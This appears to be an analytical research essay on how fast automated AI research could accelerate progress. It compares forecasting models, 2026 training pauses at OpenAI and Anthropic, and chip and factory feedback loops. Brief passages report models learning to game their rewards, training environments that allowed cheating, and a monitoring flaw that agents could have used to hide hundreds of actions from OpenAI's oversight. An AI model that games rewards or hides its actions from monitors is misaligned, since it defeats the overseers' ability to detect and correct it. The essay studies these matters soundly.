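In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world slowly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. People and organisations, they say, can change how they work only so fast. For example, factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them.

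An AI company that automates its own research has much less to change, because it has to reorganise the work of a few thousand people who already understand the technology. Chan and colleagues add that the work is mostly digital and often easy to score, and that the company has unmatched data on its own workflows and a strong competitive reason to automate them. At Anthropic, by its own count, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent to over 80 percent in 16 months, and slow adoption elsewhere would not have prevented that rise.

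The argument for unavoidable delay is much stronger for outside use. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and compliance with regulation all take time. But these delays would not affect every use of AI equally. A virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Slow adoption could therefore hold back a defence more than the threat it is meant to counter.

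### The pauses of 2026

Davidson and Houlden assume that after full automation, nobody pauses the research to understand what is happening, make sure that AI is safe or assess legal risks. This is a reasonable assumption for estimating how fast the technology could advance, but it doesn't describe how the leading companies behaved in 2026.

After a July security incident involving its AI agents, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

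The August halt was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. The halt therefore probably delayed the loop by less than two weeks.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after another lapse in containment. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that internal inference (running the models for the company's own purposes) resumed on the same day. Halting internal inference affects the loop directly, because models can't do research while they aren't running.

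Anthropic also paused training on its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks over the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still awaiting human review. In November the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted this delay, and that Anthropic had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

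OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days within about three months, which is noticeable but modest beside a three-month training run. The same pauses would matter much more in a faster loop. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a two-week pause would lose as much progress as 20 weeks produce at the present pace. If three years of progress would otherwise take four months, a single six-week halt would lengthen that period by more than a third.

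Companies are also making some of these checks routine. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The review before internal deployment could slow the loop even if customers never received the model. A forecast with no human pauses now has to assume that companies would drop these new procedures or make them almost instantaneous.

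### People can't check everything

Routine checks are more likely to cause long delays if people have to do them. If reviewers can clear 100 training environments a week, no more than 100 can enter training, whether the company produces 150 or 15,000.

In spring 2026, Anthropic was similarly producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using for problems including broken tasks and ways for a model to earn rewards by cheating.

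Anthropic also found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. An overloaded review process can therefore let more mistakes through as well as delay work. A company that kept its reviews quick under such pressure might be checking very little.

In ordinary software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Human review could explain part of the gap, but so could testing, product decisions, or extra code that wasn't worth releasing. The gap may also be smaller in AI research, because researchers can use a program in an experiment without making it ready for customers.

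Automated checks are much faster. OpenAI uses software to monitor its models' activity during training, and aims to have it raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitors.

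On a fixed stock of chips, that overhead would reduce the number of AI researchers by about a sixth. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.3, this would slow software progress by only about 5 percent. False alarms could cause more delay, because people have to investigate them. If a million AI researchers each set off one serious false alarm a year, staff would have about 2,700 to investigate each day.

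OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, which would let safeguards grow along with the workforce. But Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rely on AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. Monitoring can also fail. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw, found in a pilot review, that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

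As people do less of the research, they may also lose the expertise they need to judge it. Each review could then take longer even as the AI systems get faster.

### A deliberate wait in every round

Better AI can shorten a test or a repair, but not a fixed waiting period. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such a period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

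The table shows the factor by which each wait would lengthen a round, on the pessimistic assumption that no useful research happens during the wait.

| Round without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 30 days | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 days | 2.4 | 7 | 10 |

A 14-day wait adds little to a three-month round but more than doubles the length of a ten-day one. The actual delay would be smaller, since Anthropic's rule restricts only the new model and older ones could continue the research. A wait also sets a minimum length for each round without limiting how much software can improve in it.

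The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improvement, once it takes off, runs through six more generations of models. Anthropic's rule of 14 days per generation would then add 84 days in total. That is a serious delay for a process that would otherwise take three months, but very little time to solve a problem that might need years of work.

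### Which delays would last?

Companies would keep some checks despite competition because they make the research better. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after it saw signs that a model was learning to game its rewards. A competitor that skipped this step would have saved three days but ended up with a less trustworthy AI researcher. Checks that stop a company's agents from damaging its own systems also serve the company's interests. These checks take time for technical reasons, though better tools could make them faster.

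Competition is more likely to erode pauses whose benefits go mostly to other people. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. The new policy commits Anthropic to pursuing goals from a published roadmap once its models can automate research to a specified degree, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company describes these goals as "no hard commitments".

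Later that year Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, so a company may wait even without a formal commitment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however many days that takes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will do so. Such a standard could cause a long delay when a problem is hard and almost none when it is easy, but a company under pressure could decide too soon that it had met the standard.

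A company's lead limits how long it can wait without falling behind. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company waited 90 days in every round and an equally fast competitor didn't wait at all, a six-month lead would be gone after two rounds. With a 14-day wait, it would last about 13 rounds.

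A law could impose the same wait on every American company, which would remove the disadvantage at home, but it would not bind companies in China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Without one, a government that feared losing its lead would have much the same reason as a company to shorten the wait.

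## Which combinations give many orders of magnitude in a short time?

A 14-day wait slows progress only a little when research is slow but a great deal when it is fast, so its effect depends on the other conditions. To show how the conditions interact, the next two subsections take one example and change one thing at a time. These runs are illustrative arithmetic with the growth equation, not published forecasts.

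### One example, run several ways

With Chan and colleagues' starting values, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. If the ceiling is distant and there is no lag, software becomes ten times as good in about 11 months. The next nine orders of magnitude take less than eight more months, compared with about 11 years at today's pace.

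Now suppose software can improve only tenfold before it reaches its ceiling. The burst then ends after the same 11 months. At today's pace, that gain would have taken 15 months, so hardly anyone would call this an explosion, although the returns to research are as good as before.

If the ceiling is distant but λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. (With λ at 1, this is an r of 0.83, which researchers estimated for the chess program Stockfish.) The first factor of ten takes 18 months, not much longer than before, but ten orders of magnitude take about 250 years.

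In the last run, λ − β is again 0.39, but each system's gains reach research only once every three months. If β is rounded to 1, software improves at a steady rate within each round, and the systems that started the round set that rate. After 18 months software is about 18 times as good, compared with about 1,900 times without the lag. It still passes ten orders of magnitude, after about 42 months.

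### Adding an initial speed-up

All these runs start at today's pace of progress, but full automation would probably bring a sudden jump in that pace. So the lower half of the table repeats three of the runs with software improving eight times as fast from the start.

| Run | 10-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain | Ten orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising pace, no lag | 11 months | 18 months | 19 months |
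| Rising pace, 3-month lag | 15 months | 28 months | 42 months |
| Falling pace, no lag | 18 months | 7.5 years | 250 years |
| Rising pace, no lag, 8 times faster start | 6 weeks | 2.2 months | 2.4 months |
| Rising pace, 3-month lag, 8 times faster start | 3.7 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Falling pace, no lag, 8 times faster start | 2.2 months | 11 months | 31 years |

Without a lag, the faster start divides all the times by eight. With a lag, it cuts the time to ten orders of magnitude from 42 months to 18, a factor of only 2.3. The research itself would take less than two and a half months, so the lag accounts for most of the 18. A company that automated its research and got this kind of jump would therefore gain much more from shortening its rounds than from further increasing its workforce.

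The last row shows a one-off speed-up, with r below 1. Software still becomes 1,000 times better in 11 months, an improvement that would take almost four years at today's pace. In these runs, gaining ten orders of magnitude in a year or two requires a rising pace of improvement, a distant ceiling, and either short rounds or a large jump at the start.

### How large would the jump be?

Davidson and Houlden use the eightfold figure as the median in their simulation. They compared several methods of estimating how much their assumed 900-fold rise in research labour would speed up software progress.

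One was a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that a workforce like this would make overall AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Software accounts for about half of recent progress, so Davidson and Houlden doubled the mean to get a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as having fewer bugs or running smaller experiments, their answers combined to a 14-fold speed-up overall, or 28-fold for software.

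Davidson and Houlden get a speed-up of 21 with another method, which starts from the compute each researcher would have. It relies on figures from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the part of the AI 2027 scenario about what happens once AI can do all the coding. The underlying evidence is the guess, mentioned earlier, that a tenth of the compute would slow researchers by about 40 percent, which comes from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought research at leading companies depended more on compute, and used a slowdown of 60 percent in their own calculation.

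| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Survey, overall answer | 10 |
| Survey, source by source | 28 |
| Effect of less compute per researcher | 21 |
| AI 2027 estimate for an AI that matches the best coders | 5 |
| Simple growth model | 15 |

Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, lower than four of the five figures. They wanted to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems would already have sped up research and made some of the easy discoveries before full automation. Their caution seems sensible, since the evidence is mostly guesses by a few people about a situation none of them has experienced.

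### How the simulation works

The simulation follows software from one doubling to the next. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Double the software and add the time this took to the total.
2. Multiply the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).
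3. Lower r by the fixed amount described earlier.

Here p is the λ that earlier sections used for fixed chips. If r is 2.5 and p is 0.3, each doubling takes about 88 percent as long as the one before.

Three months is shorter than most estimates of the doubling time. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and Davidson and Houlden reduced this to six to include improvements made after training. They then halved it to three because they count as a doubling any improvement that helps research as much as doubling the number of copies of the AI would. More efficient training produces smarter systems, and they judge that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of the workforce. There is little direct evidence for this estimate, as with the similar adjustment to r.

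They run the simulation many times with random values for each input:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The first three inputs have log-uniform distributions, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The distance to the ceiling is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range.

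### From doublings to years of progress

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. They credit half of that progress to software and half to hardware, so software alone has to make two years of its usual progress to match one year of overall progress. At one doubling every three months, that is eight doublings. Three years of overall progress in a single year therefore requires 24 software doublings, or one every 15 days, and ten years of progress requires 80.

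Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so the simulation represents the ceiling of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

How large an explosion sounds depends heavily on the unit. The same eighty doublings of software amount to 24 orders of magnitude in equivalent copies of an AI researcher, but only about ten in effective compute. Two forecasts that mention "ten orders of magnitude" are therefore comparable only if they count the same thing.

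### What the simulation found

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 percent that software alone will compress at least three years of progress into one, and about 20 percent that it will compress at least ten years into one. They warn against taking more than one significant figure seriously. Ten years of progress requires room for at least ten orders of magnitude of improvement, and returns that stay favourable until software is close to the ceiling.

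Davidson and Houlden conclude that 30 years of progress in a year won't happen without a major change in how AI works. This follows from their assumption that the ceiling is at most 16 years of progress away, which rules out a 30-year gain at any speed. Someone who thinks the ceiling could be 30 orders of magnitude away would reject the conclusion without disputing anything else in the model. Davidson and Houlden think a new kind of AI that needs no more effective compute is a more likely route to gains of that size than 30 orders of magnitude of extra efficiency.

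A short calculation shows how much the results depend on the initial speed-up. If software progress stayed at a constant pace after full automation, three years of progress in one year would require a sixfold initial speed-up, and ten years of progress in one year would require a 20-fold one. A speed-up drawn from a range of 2 to 32 has a 60 percent chance of being at least sixfold and a 17 percent chance of being at least 20-fold. These are almost exactly the simulation's results, even though the calculation ignores r, p and the ceiling.

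Those inputs matter in individual runs, but over a year the runs that speed up and those that slow down roughly cancel out. The headline probabilities are therefore only about as reliable as the guess about the initial jump. If the range for the jump were 1 to 16 instead of 2 to 32, the same calculation would give a 35 percent chance of three years of progress and a zero percent chance of ten.

Acceleration matters much more over four months. At a constant pace, the chance of three years' progress in that time would be 21 percent, compared with 41 percent in the simulation, and the chance of ten years' progress would be zero. The 12 percent of runs that gain ten years in four months all need a pace that keeps rising after full automation. So doubting that r is above 1 is a strong reason to reject the fastest scenarios, but a fairly weak reason to reject three years of progress in one year.

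### Two variations on the model

The main simulation doesn't explicitly include time for retraining as the pace changes. One variant does, by requiring an extra doubling of software each time the pace doubles, which allows training to speed up as explained earlier. This hardly changes the results. The chance of ten years of progress in one year even rises from 17 to 19 percent, probably because the variant also makes progress slow down more gradually once returns have fallen.

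But this variant lets training runs keep getting shorter for as long as the pace rises. A fixed lag would slow progress more. With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, and three months between an improvement and its use in research, the first year would bring about 24 doublings, or three years of progress. Even a 32-fold initial speed-up would bring only about 57 doublings, or seven years. Both figures are rough calculations that ignore the ceiling, which would lower them. Reaching ten years of progress in that first year would require shorter rounds or an r well above the median. If r stayed at 3.6, for example, even the median speed-up would pass ten years of progress in the fourth round.

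The second variant starts before full automation. AI assistance at first makes software progress 10 percent faster, and over five years the speed-up grows to a factor of between 2 and 32. Because the simulation begins earlier, it uses a median r of 1.7 and the more distant ceiling mentioned above.

| Amount of progress | Main model | Gradual automation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years within one year | 56% | 59% |
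| 10 years within one year | 17% | 32% |
| 3 years within four months | 41% | 48% |
| 10 years within four months | 12% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden say that their overall conclusion holds in both variants. It clearly does for three years of progress, but the probability of ten years of progress almost doubles from one variant to the other. They suggest this is because the values for r and the ceiling are more favourable, another sign that the extreme outcomes depend heavily on inputs nobody can yet measure well.

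### AI 2027: dividing human years by a multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the speed of an explosion in a very different way. They avoid a single measure of software quality and define four levels of AI:

- A superhuman coder can do the work of the best coder at a leading AI company, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all AI research.
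- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher at the company than that person is above the median one, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale.
- Superintelligence is far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

The time each step takes is estimated as the time human researchers would need to complete it on fixed hardware without help from AI, divided by the factor by which AI systems speed up the work.

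| Step | Years for humans alone (median) | Multiplier at start and end | Time with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | About 4 months |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | About 2 months |

The multiplier rises exponentially during each step. For the second step, the calculation is

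19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln(10) ≈ 0.3 years

The forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and its median date for superintelligence is April 2028, about 13 months later. The median times for the three steps add up to only about nine months. The overall median is longer because each step has a small chance of taking extremely long, so in many simulations at least one of them is slow.

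The figure of 19 years depends heavily on a few judgements. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume ten years of research before AI matches the company's median researcher and five more before it matches the best one, which raises the total by half. The next step is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which adds the 19 years. If the climb from median to best took ten years instead of five, the next step would take 60 years. Their 80 percent range for that step is 2.3 to 380 years. For the final step it is 2.4 to a million years, although they think the top of that range is probably too high.

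Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that their central assumptions imply an r of about 4, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Most of the difference comes from how they treat new capabilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that, besides gains in efficiency, one should measure how much more compute an old method would need to match a new result, which can be an enormous amount. As an analogy, they say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs.

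The analogy is a good reason to think that efficiency figures leave something out. But it doesn't show how often researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find such improvements, and r would be 4 only if they found them regularly. By Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation, their own model gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

### The AI Futures Model: better choice of experiments

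In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, replaced its forecast with a more detailed simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the coding, a company can write far more experiments than its chips can run, so faster coding helps less and less. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment.

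Progress can accelerate through better taste alone if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's inputs, this happens in 38 percent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes about 20 percent longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. AI 2027 had assumed that each doubling would take about 30 percent less time than the last. Doubling times shrink by at least that much in only 17 percent of the new simulations.

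Most of this difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste. The AI Futures Project based the new estimate on how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on various measures. This is indirect, but it uses data, whereas AI 2027 had to infer the rate from guesses about how long human researchers would take.

| | Davidson and Houlden | AI 2027 | AI Futures Model |
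|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Full automation of AI research | Superhuman coder | Full automation of coding |
| Computing hardware | Fixed | Fixed | Growing |
| What drives progress | Software efficiency, adjusted for new capabilities | Human research time divided by a multiplier | Mainly research taste, with some help from coding and new chips |
| Central r | 1.2 | About 4 | About 0.8 from taste alone |
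| Speed | 60% chance of 3 years' progress in one | Superintelligence in about a year (median) | Superintelligence within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43% |

The last column includes growth in computing power, so it isn't a forecast of a software explosion. Some of its simulations reach superintelligence only because the company keeps adding chips. Lifland also adjusts the results by judgement, raising 26 percent to 30 and 43 percent to 60. He does this partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing, and partly because companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

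In eight months, the same group revised its forecast from an r well above 1 to one below 1 in the median case, mainly by changing how it estimated one quantity and with little new evidence about the world. Kokotajlo trusts the new model more for an explosion's starting date than for its speed, and says that disagreements about how to model the process currently matter more than evidence about the inputs.

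Forecasts of when an explosion could start have also moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI system that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's model, explosions that start earlier also tend to be faster, though an earlier start doesn't by itself make them so.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

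Davidson and Houlden draw each input independently. They discuss the objection that r and p aren't independent. Both depend on how much researchers get in each other's way, and r also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, so it might seem better to draw those underlying quantities instead.

They reply that the data are mostly evidence about r. Suppose past research is strong evidence that r is 2. If labour then turns out to be more useful than expected, the difficulty of finding ideas must also be rising faster than expected, or r would not be 2. Drawing r and p separately is consistent with this. The reply is convincing for those two inputs, but it doesn't justify treating the initial speed-up and the ceiling as unrelated to r.

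Davidson and Houlden give a reason to expect the three inputs to be connected. If weaker AI systems make many of the easy discoveries before full automation, the initial jump will be smaller, r will be lower and the ceiling will be closer. If few of those discoveries have been made, all three inputs will be more favourable. Linking the inputs would produce more very small explosions and more very large ones. It would probably change the 20 percent chance of ten years of progress more than the 60 percent chance of three, because ten years needs several favourable inputs at once.

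The AI Futures Model assumes, among other connections, that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste. Doublings shorten faster than in AI 2027 in 35 percent of the simulations where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, but in only about 17 percent of all simulations. If the model is right about the connection, an early arrival of full automation would be evidence for a faster explosion.

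However, the starting date is very sensitive to one uncertain input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the assumption about how the difficulty of doubling an AI system's time horizon changes can move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Such an input can strongly link early dates to fast explosions in the simulations, even if they are not linked in reality.

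### Combining the probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of each condition for an explosion can understate the chance that all of them hold, because the conditions may share a cause. Suppose there are five conditions and each has a 70 percent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 17 percent. But suppose they all depend on how good AI becomes at research judgement, and are otherwise independent. If each condition has a 95 percent chance of holding when AI judgement is excellent and 45 percent when it is mediocre, and both cases are equally likely, each condition still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is 40 percent.

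To avoid this mistake, each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. For example, training runs should be more likely to shrink to a few days if AI has already made software a million times more efficient than it is today. Basing that probability on a general impression of training runs today counts some of the pessimism twice.

Long lists also magnify small errors. If someone makes the probability of each of six conditions 20 percent too low in relative terms, the product is about a quarter of what it should be. Estimates of speed have the same problem, except that the errors make them too high. Kokotajlo and Lifland once listed all the ways a superhuman AI researcher would speed up research and multiplied the speedups together, which gave a factor of 417. Two less detailed methods gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. Similarly, the five researchers whose separate answers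 combined to 14 had given an overall figure of only 5.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that every item on the list is necessary. In the runs at the start of this section, a thousandfold gain within a year was possible with a falling pace or with a three-month lag, as long as the initial jump was large. A calculation that required both a rising pace and a short lag would leave out those cases and underestimate the probability.

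Considering each condition by itself leads to the opposite error, overestimating the chance of an explosion. Chan and colleagues examine diminishing returns, compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes one at a time, and conclude that an explosion is consistent with the existing evidence. That is reasonable as a conclusion about what is possible, but several obstacles that each look minor can together make an explosion unlikely. If each of the five independently had a 20 percent chance of preventing an explosion, the chance of getting past all five would be only 33 percent. Tadepalli's 49 percent for both requirements together was similarly lower than the figure for either one alone.

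Davidson and Houlden's inputs give a 60 percent chance that the ceiling is far enough away to allow ten years of progress within one year. Their simulation reaches ten years in 18 percent of all runs, so the chance of reaching it when there is enough room is about 30 percent. The model sets no minimum length for a round, so that condition has to be applied separately. Someone who thought there was an even chance that rounds could become short enough in the runs that reach ten years would reduce 18 percent to 9. They would then have to add back the runs that could still gain ten years with longer rounds, and allow separately for companies or governments that decide to slow down.

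## Could better chips and more factories supply what software lacks?

Most of these forecasts hold the stock of chips fixed. If r stays below 1 in such a model, better software can't keep speeding up AI progress by itself. But AI could also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. An explosion driven partly by hardware would probably start later and more slowly, so a self-sustaining software loop looks necessary for the fastest kind of explosion but not for every kind.

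### Three loops

Leaving aside regulation and conflict, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates the chance that each loop would speed up after AI had fully automated it. The paper describes these estimates as very rough.

| Loop | Chance of acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for improvement | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude | Training a model (months) |
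| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | About 6 | Refitting factories and making the chips (many months) |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | About 5, using energy captured on Earth | Building chip factories (years) |

The slower feedback loops are more promising. Together, better software, better chips and more chip factories have a 90 percent chance of making progress accelerate, with room for about 23 orders of magnitude of improvement, but this combination includes the loop with the longest delay.

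Forethought expects AI to take over work on software first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software companies can record their own work and use it as training data. Much of the knowledge in chipmaking is held at other firms, where experienced engineers pass it on to apprentices, and testing a new manufacturing process takes physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and progress in robotics has been relatively slow.

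### Better chips

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print their circuits). The same factories then produce chips that do more computation, which run more AI researchers.

Past returns to research on computing hardware were high, with an r of about 5. But that figure counts equipment as well as labour, and AI would multiply only the labour. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, labour has to account for more than a fifth of research effort for the loop to accelerate. If the elasticity is lower, equipment would become the bottleneck, as chips can in software research. This may be why Forethought gives the loop only a 65 percent chance of accelerating.

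Physics limits how far chip technology can improve. Forethought measures this limit in operations per joule, starting from Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing must use to erase one bit of information. One joule is enough for at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit result, so it erases at least 8 bits, or about 10 with intermediate steps. The limit is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's level of about 10¹³. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit.

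Only about 2 of those orders of magnitude, a 200-fold gain, are available with the present type of chip. The rest would require a different technology, and the existence of a physical limit is no evidence that anyone can develop a technology that reaches it. A cautious estimate of what this loop could add within a few years is therefore much closer to 2 orders of magnitude than to 6.

Delays also vary within the loop. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design straight away, but an advance at ASML helps only after the company has built new machines and chipmakers have installed them.

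### More factories

In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them. Forethought argues that growth in this loop would accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which alone gives steady exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots makes growth speed up. Scarce minerals could slow this, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

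*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the speed of exponential growth from American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A fully automated economy that reinvested everything could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and has no workers for extra factories. Binder assumes no new technology, so the estimate is probably conservative, but it applies only to an economy that has already replaced its workers.

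One doubling a year would transform the economy but would not by itself be an intelligence explosion. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, and if half of that progress came from hardware, physical computing power has doubled about 1.7 times a year. It has been able to grow faster than the economy because AI companies have been buying a growing share of the world's output. Once that share can't rise much further, computing power can grow only as fast as better chips and a larger economy allow.

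Energy limits chip production. In early 2025, Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. Raising that share a hundredfold and capturing about 3,000 times as much energy with solar power on Earth would allow 300,000 times as much computing at the same efficiency. Capturing all the sun's output in space would multiply that by another billion. Reaching these limits would require an industry that covers much of the planet or surrounds the sun, so they have little bearing on what could happen in the first few years.

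Forethought thinks that chip production might eventually double in days, since the number of fruit flies, and so of fruit fly brains, can double that fast. It concedes that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run many different programs, and that flexible hardware may take longer to make.

### Loops that fail alone can succeed together

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues extend the growth equation to a network of sectors, where research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better software can help design chips, and better chips can run more software research. The economy provides another feedback loop, because higher output pays for more research.

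The growth rate keeps rising if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none of them could do so alone.

Improving software and chips together can accelerate progress even when improving either alone would not. Suppose the amount of AI research labour is proportional to software quality multiplied by chip quality, and each doubling of cumulative research brings 0.5 doublings of software quality and 0.7 doublings of chip quality. If only software improved, research would slow down, because each doubling of cumulative research would add only half a doubling of labour. Research would also slow down if only chips improved. If both improved, each doubling of cumulative research would make software 1.41 times as good and chips 1.62 times as good, so the supply of AI labour would rise 2.3-fold. Progress would accelerate because labour would more than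 double.

If the figure for chip quality were only 0.3, the total would be 0.8 and progress would slow. If AI also earned enough money for its owners to buy more chips, adding another 0.3 doublings, the total would be 1.1. Progress would then accelerate, although any two of the three loops would total less than 1.

Even with a total of 0.8, AI labour would grow five times as fast as the chip stock, measured in logarithms, because each gain would lead to another 80 percent as large. If people kept increasing the chip stock by 15 percent a year, AI labour would roughly double each year.

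Davidson and colleagues calibrated their simulation of a singularity within six years to recent trends in AI progress, so doubts about whether those trends would last also apply to the simulation. Because it assumes only 5 percent automation outside software, it is better evidence that small amounts of automation elsewhere can matter than that the six-year figure is right. Ord's theorem implies that growth could become infinite only if the delays in making chips shrank towards zero.

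### What extra chips buy, and when

More hardware helps with both limits that a fixed stock of chips imposes on software. Suppose one company's software has reached its ceiling at 1,000 times its original quality. Quadrupling its chips would raise its effective compute from 1,000 to 4,000 times the starting level. Suppose another company has plenty of AI labour but can't run enough experiments, which limits its research effort to twice the original level. Quadrupling its chips would raise that limit to eight times the original level.

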